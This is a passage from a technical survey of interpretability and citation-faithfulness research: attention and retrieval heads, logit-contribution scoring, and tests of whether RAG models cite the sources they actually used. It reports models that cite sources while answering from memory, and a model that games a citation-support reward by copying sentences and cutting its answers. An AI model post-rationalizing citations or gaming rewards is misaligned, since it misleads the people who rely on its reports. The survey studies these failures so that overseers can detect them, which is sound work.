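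Let xᵢ be the activation vector at position i. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that position i gives to position j is

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) ),

where softmax turns the matches into proportions. The head then adds this vector to the running total at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

W_V extracts content from each position, and W_O maps that content to the head's output. Neither matrix appears in the first formula, so two heads with identical attention can produce completely different outputs.

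At the end of the network, the model compares the finished activations with a vector u_y for each possible next token y. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The direct contribution of one head, reading from position j, to the logit of y is therefore

φⱼ = Aⱼ (u_y · W_O W_V xⱼ).

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give an example with invented numbers. The correct answer is "Yuki", and two heads read the words "Eiffel Tower" in the relevant passage:

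| | Attention on "Eiffel Tower" | Effect on "Yuki" per unit of attention | Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

Head A gives the phrase almost four times as much attention as head B but contributes nothing to the answer. Head B multiplies the odds of "Yuki" against any other token by about 3.7, if nothing else changes. An attention map displays the weights Aᵢⱼ, so it would make head A look more important.

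### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order. Each network had one attention layer, which blended the positions before the final prediction. They found that the attention weights correlated only weakly with the effects of removing words. Searching one text at a time, they also easily found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that the original weights couldn't reliably explain the prediction.

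Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even if others are possible.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they gave every word equal weight, the F1 score for sorting news articles by topic only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task couldn't settle the dispute. For the other tasks, they took the attention weights from a trained network and gave them to a simpler classifier that looks at each word separately. They also trained an "adversarial" network to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible, and tested its weights in the same way:

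| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes diagnosis | Type of anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

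The original weights performed better than equal weights on every task, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights performed much worse than the original weights on three tasks, but on anaemia they seemed to work just as well despite being very different.

The formula for a head's output helps explain both findings. The output is the sum, over positions, of attention multiplied by content, so if two positions hold similar content, attention can move from one to the other without changing the result. This happens easily in a recurrent network, because each position includes information from the words around it. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that word importance was easier to predict from attention combined with its gradient, which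 measures how much the output would change if the attention did. The gradient supplies some of the information about content that attention weights lack.

Attention maps can be just as uninformative in modern language models. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word. When the model was most likely to use it anyway, average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages could hide differences in a few heads, but an overseer couldn't have used them alone to tell the failures from the successes.

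For the warranty question, an attention map might show several heads attending to "two years" as the model answers. The overseer still wouldn't know whether those heads wrote that term into the computation or whether a multilayer perceptron added a one-year term from the weights at the same position.

### Heads that copy from the context

When a model copies text, what a head reads and what the model writes are the same token, which makes the relevant heads easier to find. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Whenever the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence, a head got credit if its strongest attention was on that same token in the text. The head's retrieval score is

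(number of tokens credited to the head) / (number of tokens in the hidden sentence).

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

They then masked, or disabled, 20 of the highest-scoring heads in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the hidden-sentence test fell to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. The model still wrote fluently but made things up, such as a recommendation to go to the beach.

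Masking also harmed written reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, when the model wrote out its reasoning:

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No heads masked | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 50 retrieval heads masked | 22.1% | 26.1% |
| 50 random heads masked | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| 100 retrieval heads masked | 2.0% | 24.8% |
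| 100 random heads masked | 21.3% | 29.3% |

When the model gave only an answer, its MMLU score stayed between 54% and 57% whichever heads were masked. Wu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning depends on retrieval heads because each step has to refer back to the question and earlier steps. Some of the damage was not specific to retrieval heads, since masking 100 random heads more than halved the GSM8K score.

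One example from Wu and colleagues contains errors of both retrieval and use. A customer buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42, which comes to $243. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model left out the shoes, priced the trousers at $22 and answered $125. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to the model missing details in the question. But the model also calculated three times $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50, which is a failure of use.

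*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested single steps of written reasoning, in which a model must find the next item in a long list. When the researchers disabled enough of the heads that focus on that item, the model named it correctly less often than when they disabled random heads in the same layers. This is more direct evidence that written reasoning involves repeated retrieval, because the test measures the next step instead of the final answer.

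Further training mostly leaves retrieval heads in place. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the heads' retrieval scores in a base model and in a version developed from it. Correlations between model families were close to zero, as expected, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. An overseer could therefore probably keep the same list of heads after fine-tuning a model, but would need a new list for a model from another family.

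The list also depends on how researchers look for the heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detection methods and found that their lists overlapped by only 22% for a Qwen model and 47% for an OLMo model. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), the eight heads best for ranking search results in Llama-3.1 8B included none of the top eight from the hidden-sentence test.

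### Heads that carry meaning without copying

The copying test fails when the answer doesn't repeat the words of the passage. Gema and colleagues ran it on NoLiMa, a set of questions that a model can answer only by understanding the hidden sentence. The highest copying score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary hidden-sentence tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Their alternative, logit-contribution scoring, measures what each head writes towards the correct answer:

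1. Add up φ over the tokens of the relevant passage to get Φ⁺.
2. Add up φ over the rest of the context and scale the total to the length of the passage to get Φ⁻.
3. Average Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over the answer tokens of many questions that the model answered correctly.

In their worked example, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting this average from 4.7 leaves 4.47. The subtraction matters because some heads make "Yuki" more likely wherever they read, perhaps because it is a common name in the test.

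On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 copying heads reduced it only to 0.292. The model could still recall facts from its weights and do simple sums, such as 47 + 23, about as well as before.

This result could be circular, because the method selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, and disabling such heads is bound to lower it. To check, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that also contributed strongly to the correct answer but drew mostly on tokens outside the relevant passage, and performance barely changed.

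They also repeated the scoring with attention weights in place of φ. Disabling the heads selected this way reduced the Qwen3-8B score to 0.148. About half of the improvement over copying scores therefore came from comparing the passage with the rest of the context, and the other half from measuring what heads write. The two versions did about equally well on two of the six models, and the attention version did better on the largest Gemma model. Attention weights can therefore help identify important heads over many questions, even though they are weak evidence about a single answer.

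The method measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can miss heads whose output later layers transform. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads by activation patching instead, only two or three of the top ten stayed the same in each of the two models they checked. They recommend treating the top heads as working as a group. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) draws a similar distinction in models that process images, between heads that select the right input and heads that encode the answer, and suggests looking for it in text models.

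On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling the 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 8%. Across six models and two harder tests, however, disabling these heads did more damage than disabling copying heads or random heads in only six of twelve comparisons.

### Using the same heads for other tasks and models

An overseer would like to find the heads once and then monitor them on new tasks. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether this would work, using eight tasks that each required a model to extract a different kind of fact from the annual reports of US companies. They ranked the heads of three open models on each task, disabled the top heads for one task, and measured accuracy on all eight.

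Within a model, disabling the heads for one task also did widespread damage to the other tasks. The amount of damage that disabling a task's heads did in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in how much damage the corresponding heads did in another. Which tasks were vulnerable was more consistent between models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. Patching the heads' original outputs back in recovered much of the lost probability of the correct answer, while restoring other heads did not.

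These results suggest that a company with one model and one type of document could use a single list of heads for many questions. Less similar tasks may need different lists. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that the heads for answering questions differed considerably from those for citing documents in a summary.

### Task heads, retrieval heads and parametric heads

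Work on retrieval heads mostly leaves out heads that draw on knowledge stored in the weights. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for both kinds in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, AttnLRP, works backwards through the network from the answer, dividing credit for it among the components.

They calculated each head's average credit R in two situations. In the open-book case, a document contained a false answer and the model gave that answer. In the closed-book case, there was no document and the model answered correctly from memory. Each head's score is the difference:

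D = average R(open-book) − average R(closed-book).

The 100 heads with the highest scores are *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are *parametric heads*. Some in-context heads are *task heads*, which process the question, and others are *retrieval heads*, which copy the answer from the document.

The researchers tested these roles using biographies of real people. They recorded the output of task heads while a model processed a question, such as one about a birthplace, and inserted that output while the model processed another biography with no question. Llama answered the missing question 95% of the time, compared with 18% for random heads. When they increased the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title hidden in a biography, Llama copied the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% for random heads. When they inserted the output of parametric heads from a prompt about one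 person into a question about another, Llama gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7%. The evidence for the parametric heads is therefore weaker, perhaps because much of a model's knowledge is in its multilayer perceptrons, which the study did not examine.

Disabling the parametric heads had little effect on open-book answers, but disabling the in-context heads reduced closed-book accuracy. This is probably because the in-context heads include task heads, which the model needs to understand a question even when there is no document. Switching off in-context heads to make a model answer from memory alone can therefore also make its answers less accurate.

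Kahardipraja and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to trace where an answer came from. For an answer token t, they calculated how strongly each head h writes that token, Lₕ(t), and trained a probe to combine these values into a prediction of "context" or "memory". To find the source, they chose the position j with the largest value of

Σₕ wₕ Lₕ(t) Aₕⱼ,

where wₕ is the probe's weight for the head and Aₕⱼ is the head's attention to position j. This multiplies what each head writes by where it reads, so a head like head A in the Eiffel Tower example would count for almost nothing.

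| Model | Context or memory (ROC AUC) | Correct source position, from retrieval heads | Correct source position, from AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 | 94% | 84% | 96% |

ROC AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen context answer a higher score than a randomly chosen memory answer, so guessing would give 50%. AttnLRP finds the position more accurately but requires an extra backward pass.

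These results are strong for copied answers. But the researchers trained the probe on documents that contradicted the model's memory, so the results don't show how well it works when the two agree, which is also the hardest case for the AttriWiki probe. Like TokenShapley, the method suits copied facts better than calculated ones such as the expiry date.

### Whether recall and reasoning use separate circuits

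If separate parts of the network handled retrieval and use, an overseer could monitor each part. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a separation of this kind. By recall they mean retrieving a fact from the weights. They looked for components that were more active on recall or on reasoning, disabled them, and measured the change in accuracy:

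| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Fartale and colleagues describe a consistent pattern in Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral models in their abstract, but the analysis used only Qwen2.5-7B, with 30 prompts of each type. A fall of 15 percentage points would therefore be four or five questions. They also report that their attempt to confirm the roles of attention heads by ablation was inconclusive.

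The paper is also inconsistent about where recall and reasoning are located. It describes early layers as specialised for recall and late layers for reasoning, but the only layers it consistently classified as reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18 of 28, while the recall layers included 19 and 25.

The tasks also differ in whether the prompt supplies the facts. A recall prompt asks for the capital of France. A matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The components that matter more for the reasoning prompt may therefore retrieve those facts from the context instead of drawing the conclusion. The model could also answer "Europe" from memory, without reasoning.

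Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, give a clear example of a retrieval failure that could pass for a lack of knowledge. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to about half its size and kept only one attention head in each of the last two layers. On a multiple-choice question, the first of these heads gathers the content of each option and the second combines the results so that the model can pick a letter:

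| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Tests of knowledge and common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the second | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the first | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Without either head, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, but its scores on the other tests didn't change. The effect may be smaller in the full model, which has other heads that could take over. Bick and colleagues found that maths problems and multi-step logic tests also depend on these heads, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' results on written reasoning.

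Reasoning tasks can depend on retrieval heads even if the calculation happens elsewhere, because a model can't add up prices it failed to retrieve. Stronger evidence for separation comes from experiments that damage one ability and leave the other intact. When Gema and colleagues disabled heads that retrieve from long contexts, simple arithmetic was unharmed. Goodfire's weight-editing experiment had the opposite result, harming arithmetic far more than answering from a supplied text. These results suggest that retrieving from a document and calculating rely on partly different components. However, the experiments used different models, and neither identified a general circuit for reasoning that an overseer could monitor.

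### What an overseer can monitor today

The available methods mostly cover retrieval, and all of them need access to the inside of the model:

| Method | What an overseer can learn | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Where heads read | Attention weights |
| Retrieval-head probe | Whether a copied token came from the context, and from where | Attention weights, head outputs, some of the model's weights, and training examples with known sources |
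| Logit-contribution scoring | Which heads carry answers out of a passage | Attention weights, stored value vectors, some of the model's weights, and questions with known answers |
| AttnLRP | How much each token and head contributed to an answer | All activations and a backward pass |
| Ablation and patching | Whether an answer depends on particular heads | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

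Gema and colleagues note that standard commercial interfaces don't provide the attention weights and stored vectors that their method uses. A company that rents a model through such an interface would have to rely on its provider to run these checks. A company with an open model could run them itself, but ordinary software for serving models isn't built for this. Gema and colleagues had to replace the part that generates text with their own version to disable heads, and their version handles only one request at a time. The retrieval-head probe should take less compute during normal use because it needs only the ordinary forward pass.

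With that access, a warranty assistant could raise an alert when it states a term that the probe attributes to memory, because that term would be an unrecorded input. Wu and colleagues also noticed that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads tended to attend to the first tokens of the text, which contribute little to the output. An overseer could use this pattern as another warning sign, but it would need testing on ordinary documents first. Neither signal shows whether the model added two years to the purchase date correctly, so the overseer would still have to check the calculation.

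## Testing whether a citation names the source that was used

Most people who check a model's answer can't look at its attention heads, so they open the cited document and look for the claim. If they find it, they know that the document supports the claim, but not that the model got the claim there.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues proposed a definition in December 2024 that separates the two. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if:

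- a is one of the documents in the model's context,
- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

Citation correctness is the support condition alone, while citation faithfulness requires all three. Suppose a model says how long the warranty lasts and cites the warranty sheet, which gives a term of two years:

| Where the model got the term | Term it states | Correct citation | Faithful citation |
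|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty sheet | Two years | Yes | Yes |
| Its training | Two years | Yes | No |
| An order email with the same term | Two years | Yes | No |
| The warranty sheet, which it misread | Three years | No | No |

The output is the same in the top three rows, including the row where the model learned the term in training and its citation is post-rationalized. In the bottom row, the model did use the sheet, but the definition excludes the citation because the sheet doesn't support what the model wrote.

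*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports "cited claim faithfulness", the share of cited claims that their sources support. Wallat and colleagues would call that correctness, so a high faithfulness score may not show whether the model used its sources.

The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes a statement from the claim behind it. A model may attach a citation to the single word "tallest" when the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The cited document has to support and affect the whole claim. A page about Berlin's nightlife contains the word "Berlin", but it doesn't support the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

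The definition doesn't provide a test, so the researchers derived two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, perhaps from another document or from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. The researchers tested only the second condition, because a model can meet the first by falling back on memory, which is hard to detect from outside.

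### Planting the answer's words in another passage

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually about four tokens long, and add it to the end of another passage.
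3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

For example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "that Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited Nixon's speech as a source for the actor's name.

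| Passage that received the phrase | Times the model repeated the phrase | Times it cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That is too strong, because the 57% is how often a planted phrase led to a citation, and ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. Command R+ also cites three passages per statement on average. In the *Rocky* example, it kept both of its original citations and added Nixon's speech, so a reader could still have found a real source.

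The percentages also leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the model didn't repeat the phrase. If we count those as cases where the planted phrase had no effect, the rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%.

### Subtracting what happens without the planted words

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence into another passage, and calculated

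attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted).

The second term depends on how the researchers chose the passage:

- **Relevant but uncited.** The control is 0. Taking the planted words away restores the original input, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives its original answer again. The researchers had chosen this passage because that answer didn't cite it for the sentence.
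- **Cited for something else.** The control is 100% if the researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, because they chose the passage for being cited already. The model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases after planting, which would look like very widespread post-rationalization without the control. The attributable rate is actually negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points.
- **Random.** Here the researchers replace one passage with another from a different question, which could attract a citation by itself. They had to measure this control, and found that the model cited the new passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

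The result for passages cited for something else depends on which citations are counted. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only those on the sentence whose words they had copied, the control fell to almost zero and the attributable rate was 10.6 to 19.7 points.

The control therefore casts more doubt on the 55% than on the other two figures for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues describe checking the citations for the planted phrase itself, so their control was probably well below 100%, but they didn't measure it. The 12% and 57% should mostly hold if Command R+ answers the same way when it gets the same input twice.

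Khan and Bhuyan also object to leaving out cases where the phrase didn't reappear. In their control runs, where nothing was planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them before. They therefore kept every case.

They ran the test on four sets of questions, and compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, mainly from a reward for final answers that matched a reference answer. The table shows the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages:

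| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, probably in part because the Qwen models could give only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage could be cited only in place of the real source, not alongside it. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether either difference explains its low rates.

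None of the agents improved on the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's three-point increase on RAGTruth. These results are expected, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. This may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Agents might also cite differently when they choose their own sources.

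### Whether citing the planted passage is a mistake

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could be following its instructions, rather than post-rationalizing, when it cites the passage. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, and this passage does contain the words once the researchers have planted them.

This reading is more convincing for some passages than for others. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that already mentioned the Joker, and the citation moved from the article about Ledger to that summary. The altered summary comes close to stating the claim, so citing it is a poor but understandable choice. By contrast, nothing in Nixon's speech connects Carl Weathers to Apollo Creed, even after the edit.

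If the rival reading is right, planted words should lead to more citations of related passages than of random ones. They did in both studies. For the Qwen model, the attributable rates for random passages were 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1% on the four sets of questions, all lower than for relevant passages. But a model that picks citations by matching words and topics would show the same pattern. Khan and Bhuyan suggest reading a sample of the cases by hand to see how often each explanation applies, but they haven't done this.

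Even if every moved citation is a mistake, the answer didn't necessarily come from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words. The planting test shows that the choice of citation can depend on superficial cues, but finding out where the answer came from takes a different test.

### Changing the cited fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a single fact in the retrieved passages rather than changing whole passages. They picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

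| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for nearly all the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the passages. When asked about *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three passages in which the researchers had changed the year to 1952.

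These rates depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. At first they changed the text but left the titles alone, so the model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. That model also repeated the original year more often when the change was larger: 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so 4.6% is probably closer to how often the model ignores its sources.

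In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value from the passages, gave the value it remembered, and warned that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. An overseer might prefer this to an answer that gives only one of the values, because it reveals the remembered value, which would otherwise be an unrecorded input.

Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic support checkers, models that judge whether a passage implies a claim. Four such checkers did little or no better than chance at telling memory answers from the rest. They seem to have missed the changed numbers, which a careful reader would have noticed. In the 35 memory answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no cited passage contained the value that the model gave. Abbas and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that a model answering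 from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That can't be the reason here, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage.

The explanation does apply to ordinary documents, because even a perfect support checker will approve the citation if the warranty sheet matches what the model learned in training. Like other conflict tests, the value-swap test can't show which of the two the model used in that case.

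### Sources that the model used but didn't cite

A retrieval record can also leave out documents that mattered. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compare citations with the effect of removing each document, and give each document one of four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

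One example, described in detail, is a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. A small Qwen model answered correctly and cited the right sources. One of the cited documents had only a weak influence, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output.

The labels are less informative than they sound. The influence score is mostly the share of words that change when the model answers again, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. The threshold is usually the median score for that question, so about half of the documents count as influential whatever the model does. A document labelled "hallucinated citation" might also be one of two that contain the same fact. The tool is better for choosing which documents an overseer should look at than for measuring how often citations are wrong.

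### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look for the process that produces a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with one short document. In the relevant run, the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other run, it was a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

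Just after the answer, the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference between the logits of these two tokens, D, and scored each patch as

(D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant).

When they patch activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run, a score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the model's preference for citing, and 0 means that it does nothing. They found this sequence:

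1. In the first layer, the multilayer perceptron adds information to the token "Uganda" in the document.
2. That information reaches the token "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations there could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs.
3. Many attention heads and perceptrons in layers 10 to 20 each contribute. Disrupting one particular head removed over 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%.
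4. Later layers combine these signals and make the opening bracket more likely than the full stop.

The main cue was therefore that the same name appeared in the document and the question. Van Dort and Heuss had expected that if the citation depended on how the model got the answer, the activations at the answer token, where the model writes "Kampala", would be central. Those activations carried some of the signal but weren't among its strongest sources. A warranty assistant that works this way might cite the sheet because the customer and the sheet both mention the X2, regardless of where the assistant got the two-year term.

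The comparison may overstate the importance of name matching. The irrelevant document was about a different subject, so a shared name was the most obvious difference between the two runs. Even a model that read the document carefully would need to check that it was about Uganda. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

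Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the components they had found:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.2 where the model had failed to cite | Restored over 90% of missing citations |
| Multiply by 0.6 where it had cited an irrelevant document | Removed 9 of 13 wrong citations |
| Multiply by 1.2 on HotpotQA, with several documents | Raised exactly correct sets of citations from 0.1% to 2.4% |

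This confirms that the components affect citation, but they mostly control how readily the model cites. Across the full set of single-document questions, increasing their output produced more citations to relevant documents and slightly more to irrelevant ones, while decreasing it reduced both. A developer could use this to correct a model that cites too rarely, but it wouldn't make the citations depend on where the answers came from.

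### Rewarding citations by removing the source

If models cite by superficial cues, a developer could train them to do better, but needs a reward that can tell a used source from a merely suitable one. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built one from ablation. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full context and E the sentences cited for r. The reward adds two scores:

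- **Probability drop** measures whether the cited text is necessary: log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E).
- **Probability hold** measures whether it is sufficient: log p(r | E) − log p(r | C).

The log p(r | C) terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The model scores its own citations this way, so nobody has to label examples. Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible sets of citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model on answers to 2,000 questions about documents, using the reward to teach it to prefer better citations.

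The starting model had 8 billion parameters and already wrote citations. It was tested on LongBench-Cite, a set of question-answering and summarization tasks based on long documents. GPT-4o judged how fully the cited sentences supported each statement and how many of them were relevant, and the citation F1 score combines the two. The model's score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both.

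Training could also teach the model to cite more text, because the best-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer. To counter this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. Without this step, citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

Chuang and colleagues want citations to name the sources the model uses, but GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sources supported the model's statements. The improvement therefore shows that the citations became more correct. They may also have become more faithful to the sources the model uses, but the experiment didn't measure that.

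The reward also works poorly for facts that the model already knows, a problem that Trinh and colleagues raise about removal-based scores generally. With the log-probabilities from the earlier warranty example (−0.1 with the sheet, and −4.1 or −0.3 without it, depending on whether the model knows the term), and with no other document giving the term, the rewards are:

| What the model cites | Reward if it doesn't know the term | Reward if it knows the term |
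|---|---|---|
| The warranty sheet | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| An unrelated passage | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Nothing | −4.0 | −0.2 |

For a known fact, the gap between a good citation and a bad one shrinks from 8.0 to 0.4, so small changes in wording or formatting could hide it. If the model answered from memory, the faithful choice is to cite nothing, but citing the sheet still earns a higher reward. Training on this reward could therefore encourage post-rationalization for known facts.

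Duplicates are also a problem. If an order email repeats the two-year term and the model doesn't already know the term, citing only the sheet scores 0, while citing both documents scores 4.0. The reward would push the model to cite every copy, including copies it didn't use.

Abbas and colleagues compared their own versions of these scores with the results of their value-swap test. Averaged over six models, the necessity score had a ROC AUC of 0.59 and the sufficiency score 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the context reached 0.79, but this mostly detected what the model knew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

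### Later rewards for citations

Newer training methods mostly reward citations whose text supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent, uses a language model to judge whether the cited text supports each claim fully, partly or not at all, and also rewards citations that point to a real source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on support and 40% on format. Both would give full marks to a warranty assistant that recalled the two-year term from memory and cited the sheet.

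Support rewards can also make answers worse. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with one, and the model reached 98.9% of the maximum reward by copying sentences and cutting its answers from 74 words to 14. Its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes another shortcut, citing many sources for each claim so that one might support it, and limits retrieval to discourage this.

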